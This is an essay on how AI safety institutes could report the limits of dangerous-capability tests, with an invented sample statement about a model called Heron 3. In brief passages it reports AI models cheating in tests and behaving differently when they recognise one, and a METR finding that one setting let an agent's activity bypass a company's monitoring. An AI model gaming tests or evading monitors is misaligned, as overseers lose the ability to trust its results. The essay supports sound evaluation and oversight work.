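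A test's format can also hide a capability. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59 percent on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may no longer have been able to distinguish the two models.

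An institute that doesn't know its detection rate should say so and give a range if it has grounds for one. In the example, a detection rate between 40 and 80 percent would leave a 5 to 14 percent chance that the capability is present after a clean result. If the institute has no grounds for a range, readers should remember that a clean result may mean very little. A test that flags the capability 5 percent of the time, whether or not it is present, would leave the chance at the initial 20 percent. That initial figure is also a judgement, so the institute should publish it separately and let readers substitute their own.

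### What to put in a limits statement

The statement should begin by specifying the capability the institute tested, the version of the model, the tools the model could use and whether its safeguards were on. Companies often change a model between testing and release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks evaluators whether their results come from the released version and whether they ran any evaluations they have not reported.

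An institute can also report the conditions of its tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level they can see some of its internal workings, and at the highest they can see all of them and fine-tune the model. A lack of time can be just as restrictive. For example, AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

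UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that automated tests take a few days, but the most thorough assessments, in which experts probe the model by hand, can take several weeks. An institute with only a week may therefore have to leave them out. AISI planned to start with the quick tests and go further if they turned up something concerning. But if a quick test misses a capability, the institute may never run the slower test that would have found it. The institute's statement of its limits should therefore list the tests it skipped and give the computing limit for each attempt.

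The institute should then describe which capabilities it could have missed and which attackers might find them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a test that finds no dangerous capabilities is useful for assessing misuse only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do. A small team might reasonably claim to be better at this than an amateur criminal, but not than a hostile state.

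*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every result. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the interval runs from 74 to 89 percent. This interval shows how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. It does not account for the possibility that better tools would have raised every score, or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

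The statement should also give the cause of each gap. If an institute reports only that "time was short", readers can't tell whether the company delivered the model late or the institute had too few staff. The institute should also name a remedy, its price and who can supply it. A specific price gives legislators something to argue for, as the FDA panel's did in 2008. If a company refuses access, a law could require it. According to Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, a draft EU rule would give evaluators access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and to the infrastructure that hosts it.

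Finally, readers need to know what to assume until somebody closes the gap. A specific precaution, such as keeping the model's filters on or restricting it to customers the company has vetted, is more helpful than telling them to assume the worst. Every test has limits, so that warning would follow every test and be useless. The statement also needs an expiry date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds, for instance if the company has changed the model.

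### What the published proposals cover

The most detailed reporting standard is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and non-profits (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and a report can earn full, half or no credit on each. To earn full credit on one criterion, evaluators must state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Other criteria cover how evaluators tried to bring out the model's best performance, which safeguards were active, and how long evaluators had to interpret the results before release.

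McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM mainly for companies, but an institute could apply it to its own reports. Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess reports on three leading models from spring 2025. All three reports fell short on the same seven criteria. For example, no company fully described how it had tried to get the best performance from its model, or specified what evidence would disprove its conclusions about the model. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a company could score well by clearly describing a bad test.

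The institutes have since agreed on their own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of ten members that includes the British and American institutes. Evaluators who follow it record every setting they tried and why they dropped any of them. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it does not fully cover tests of AI agents, which include AISI's most demanding cyber tests. The Canadian post discusses interpretation in more general terms.

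In the United States, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. CAISI's draft guidance on benchmark tests has a section on reporting. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions and misjudge uncertainty. According to NIST, CAISI is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

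Other proposals concern what evaluators can see. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from limited checks that rely heavily on what the company says to an audit that could rule out serious deception. They consider the top two levels unachievable at present. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing systems that monitor the company's AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring, a flaw that would be hard to find from outside.

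| Proposal | Most useful for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Describing a test and what its scores mean | Covers only chemical and biological benchmarks |
| NAAIMES | Recording settings and attempts | Leaves out interpretation |
| ISED | Deciding what each audience should see | Sets broad principles, with no scoring |
| Charnock and colleagues on access levels | Stating what the company allowed | Deep access is little use without time and skill |
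| Brundage and colleagues | Grading confidence and setting an expiry | The top two levels are not yet feasible |
| Charnock and colleagues on embedded assessments | Reporting on a company's internal systems | Depends for now on the company's consent |

An institute could take most of its statement of limits from these proposals. They are much less useful for working out what a remedy would cost and who should pay for it, perhaps because they are aimed more at companies and private evaluators than at public bodies that answer to legislators.

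### A model statement

The following statement is about an invented model, Heron 3, from an invented developer, Larkfield. The Northland AI Testing Institute is also invented.

> We found no evidence that Heron 3 can break into a well-defended company network without human help, but we cannot rule it out. From 4 to 15 March we tested the version that Larkfield plans to release, running it ten times on each of 12 simulated networks. Larkfield switched off its filters against misuse but did not let us fine-tune the model. To stay within our budget, we stopped each attempt at 20 million tokens, and in 31 of the 120 attempts Heron 3 was still making progress when we stopped it. We think a test like this finds the capability 40 to 80 percent of the time when a model has it, but this is a judgement because we have too few known examples to measure the rate. Before testing, we put the chance that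 Heron 3 had the capability at 20 percent. We now put it at 5 to 14 percent, assuming a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Repeating all 120 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens would take three weeks and cost about £120,000, which the ministry could provide. Only Larkfield can allow fine-tuning, and it refused our request of 5 March on security grounds. Until we have run the longer test and tested a fine-tuned version, we advise Larkfield to offer Heron 3 without filters only to customers it has vetted. We also advise companies to plan their defences as if attackers could use Heron 3 to break into their networks without human help. This statement expires on 30 June, or earlier if Larkfield changes the model or its tools. We have given Larkfield and the ministry a confidential annex.

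The opening sentence includes the main caveat, so a journalist who quotes it will probably quote the caveat too. The unfinished attempts are the most informative detail because they suggest a higher limit might change the result. If Heron 3 had given up in all 120 attempts, the extra £120,000 would be harder to justify.

The institute blames its budget for one gap and Larkfield for the other. Larkfield should therefore see the statement before publication, correct any factual errors and have the chance to publish a reply. The institute should keep control of the wording.

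### Objections to publishing limits

A limits statement might help people who want to misuse a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing a study's limitations but keeping a model's specific weaknesses private. The Forum represents the AI industry, which has its own reasons to be careful. Its recommendation is similar to distinguishing between a general shortage and a detail that firms can exploit. A criminal learns little from reading that Northland could not fine-tune Heron 3, because the criminal cannot fine-tune it either.

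The answer is weaker if a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can then do what the institute could not. Publishing a list of untested biological methods would also be dangerous. Test questions also need protection, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and the test then stops measuring anything useful.

Companies might also use the statement to dismiss the institute. If Northland admits that its test misses up to 60 percent of dangerous models, Larkfield could ask why anyone should believe its positive results. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies argue this way, but the arithmetic doesn't support them. In the original example, the test identifies 120 of the 200 dangerous models and wrongly flags 40 of the others, so a positive result means a 75 percent chance of danger. With a 95 percent detection rate, the chance would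 be 83 percent. A test that misses more dangerous models is therefore much less reassuring when it finds nothing, but its positive results are only slightly less reliable.

False alarms weaken a positive result. If the false-alarm rate were 20 percent instead of 5, a positive result would mean only a 43 percent chance of danger. An institute that has seen models cheat in its tests, as AISI has, should therefore estimate how many of its positive results are genuine. Otherwise, a company would be right to question those results.

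The most serious objection is that people ignore caveats when they see them all the time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, provides some indirect evidence. It discusses recent medical trials in which the researchers had identified the AI models they tested, and attributes the problem to later claims and citations by people who used the results. Better documentation alone would not have prevented the problem.

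An institute can make its caveats harder to overlook, though some readers will still remember only that the model passed. In February 2026, UK AISI set out the network's view that readers without specialist knowledge should be able to understand a report's headline findings. Consistent wording also helps because readers notice when it changes, as the Huawei board's yearly verdicts showed. The institute should leave out limits that could not affect anyone's decision. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice to work out before testing which results would change the next step. An institute can choose the caveats for its opening sentence in the same way, by asking which of them would change the next step.

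### Annexes, delays and consequences agreed in advance

Confidential annexes let an institute describe a weakness in detail to people who can fix it. Under STREAM, a company can leave out sensitive information if it shows the information to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. For its own reports, the institute would need somebody else to review the withheld information and provide the statement, perhaps an auditor or a committee of legislators with security clearance.

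But the public then has to trust a judgement it cannot check, and an annex can be used to hide information that is merely embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators in embedded assessments state whether anything removed from the public report matters to its conclusions. This safeguard is useful because the company often has a say in what is removed. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information other than an agreed description of the work.

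An institute can also delay publication. The Frontier Model Forum suggests keeping a specific weakness private until the developer has fixed it, or for a set time such as 12 months. Without a time limit, a developer could keep the weakness secret by never repairing it. But 12 months is a long time when companies release models every few weeks. People would keep relying on a clean result that the institute knew was doubtful, and the details might appear after the model had left the market. Northland could avoid most of this harm by announcing at once that its result was uncertain and withholding only the technical explanation. Some repairs are also quick, and Anthropic took less than a day to fix one of the faults that METR reported in March.

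A government and a developer could give the statement some force by agreeing on its consequences in advance. AISI's early plan was to define, before it ran its tests, which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. The same could be done for uncertainty. The two parties might agree, for example, that the developer will sell a model only to vetted customers while the top of the institute's range is above 10 percent. This rule would apply to Heron 3, where the top of the range is 14 percent.

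Such a rule would put pressure on the institute to report 9 percent, much as an automatic ban would have given Huawei's customers a reason to resist a bad verdict. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, since the range rests on judgement. Larkfield could also unfairly lose sales because the ministry would not spend £120,000 on computing power. It should bear the consequences of refusing to allow fine-tuning, though, because otherwise a company could get a better result by withholding access. A fairer agreement would restrict the model while the company withholds access, but set a deadline for the government to pay for any tests that the institute cannot afford.

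Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators working inside companies take serious concerns first to a senior safety employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. They acknowledge that going to the government could make companies less willing to take part. Any binding consequence has the same drawback while testing is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to submit its next model.
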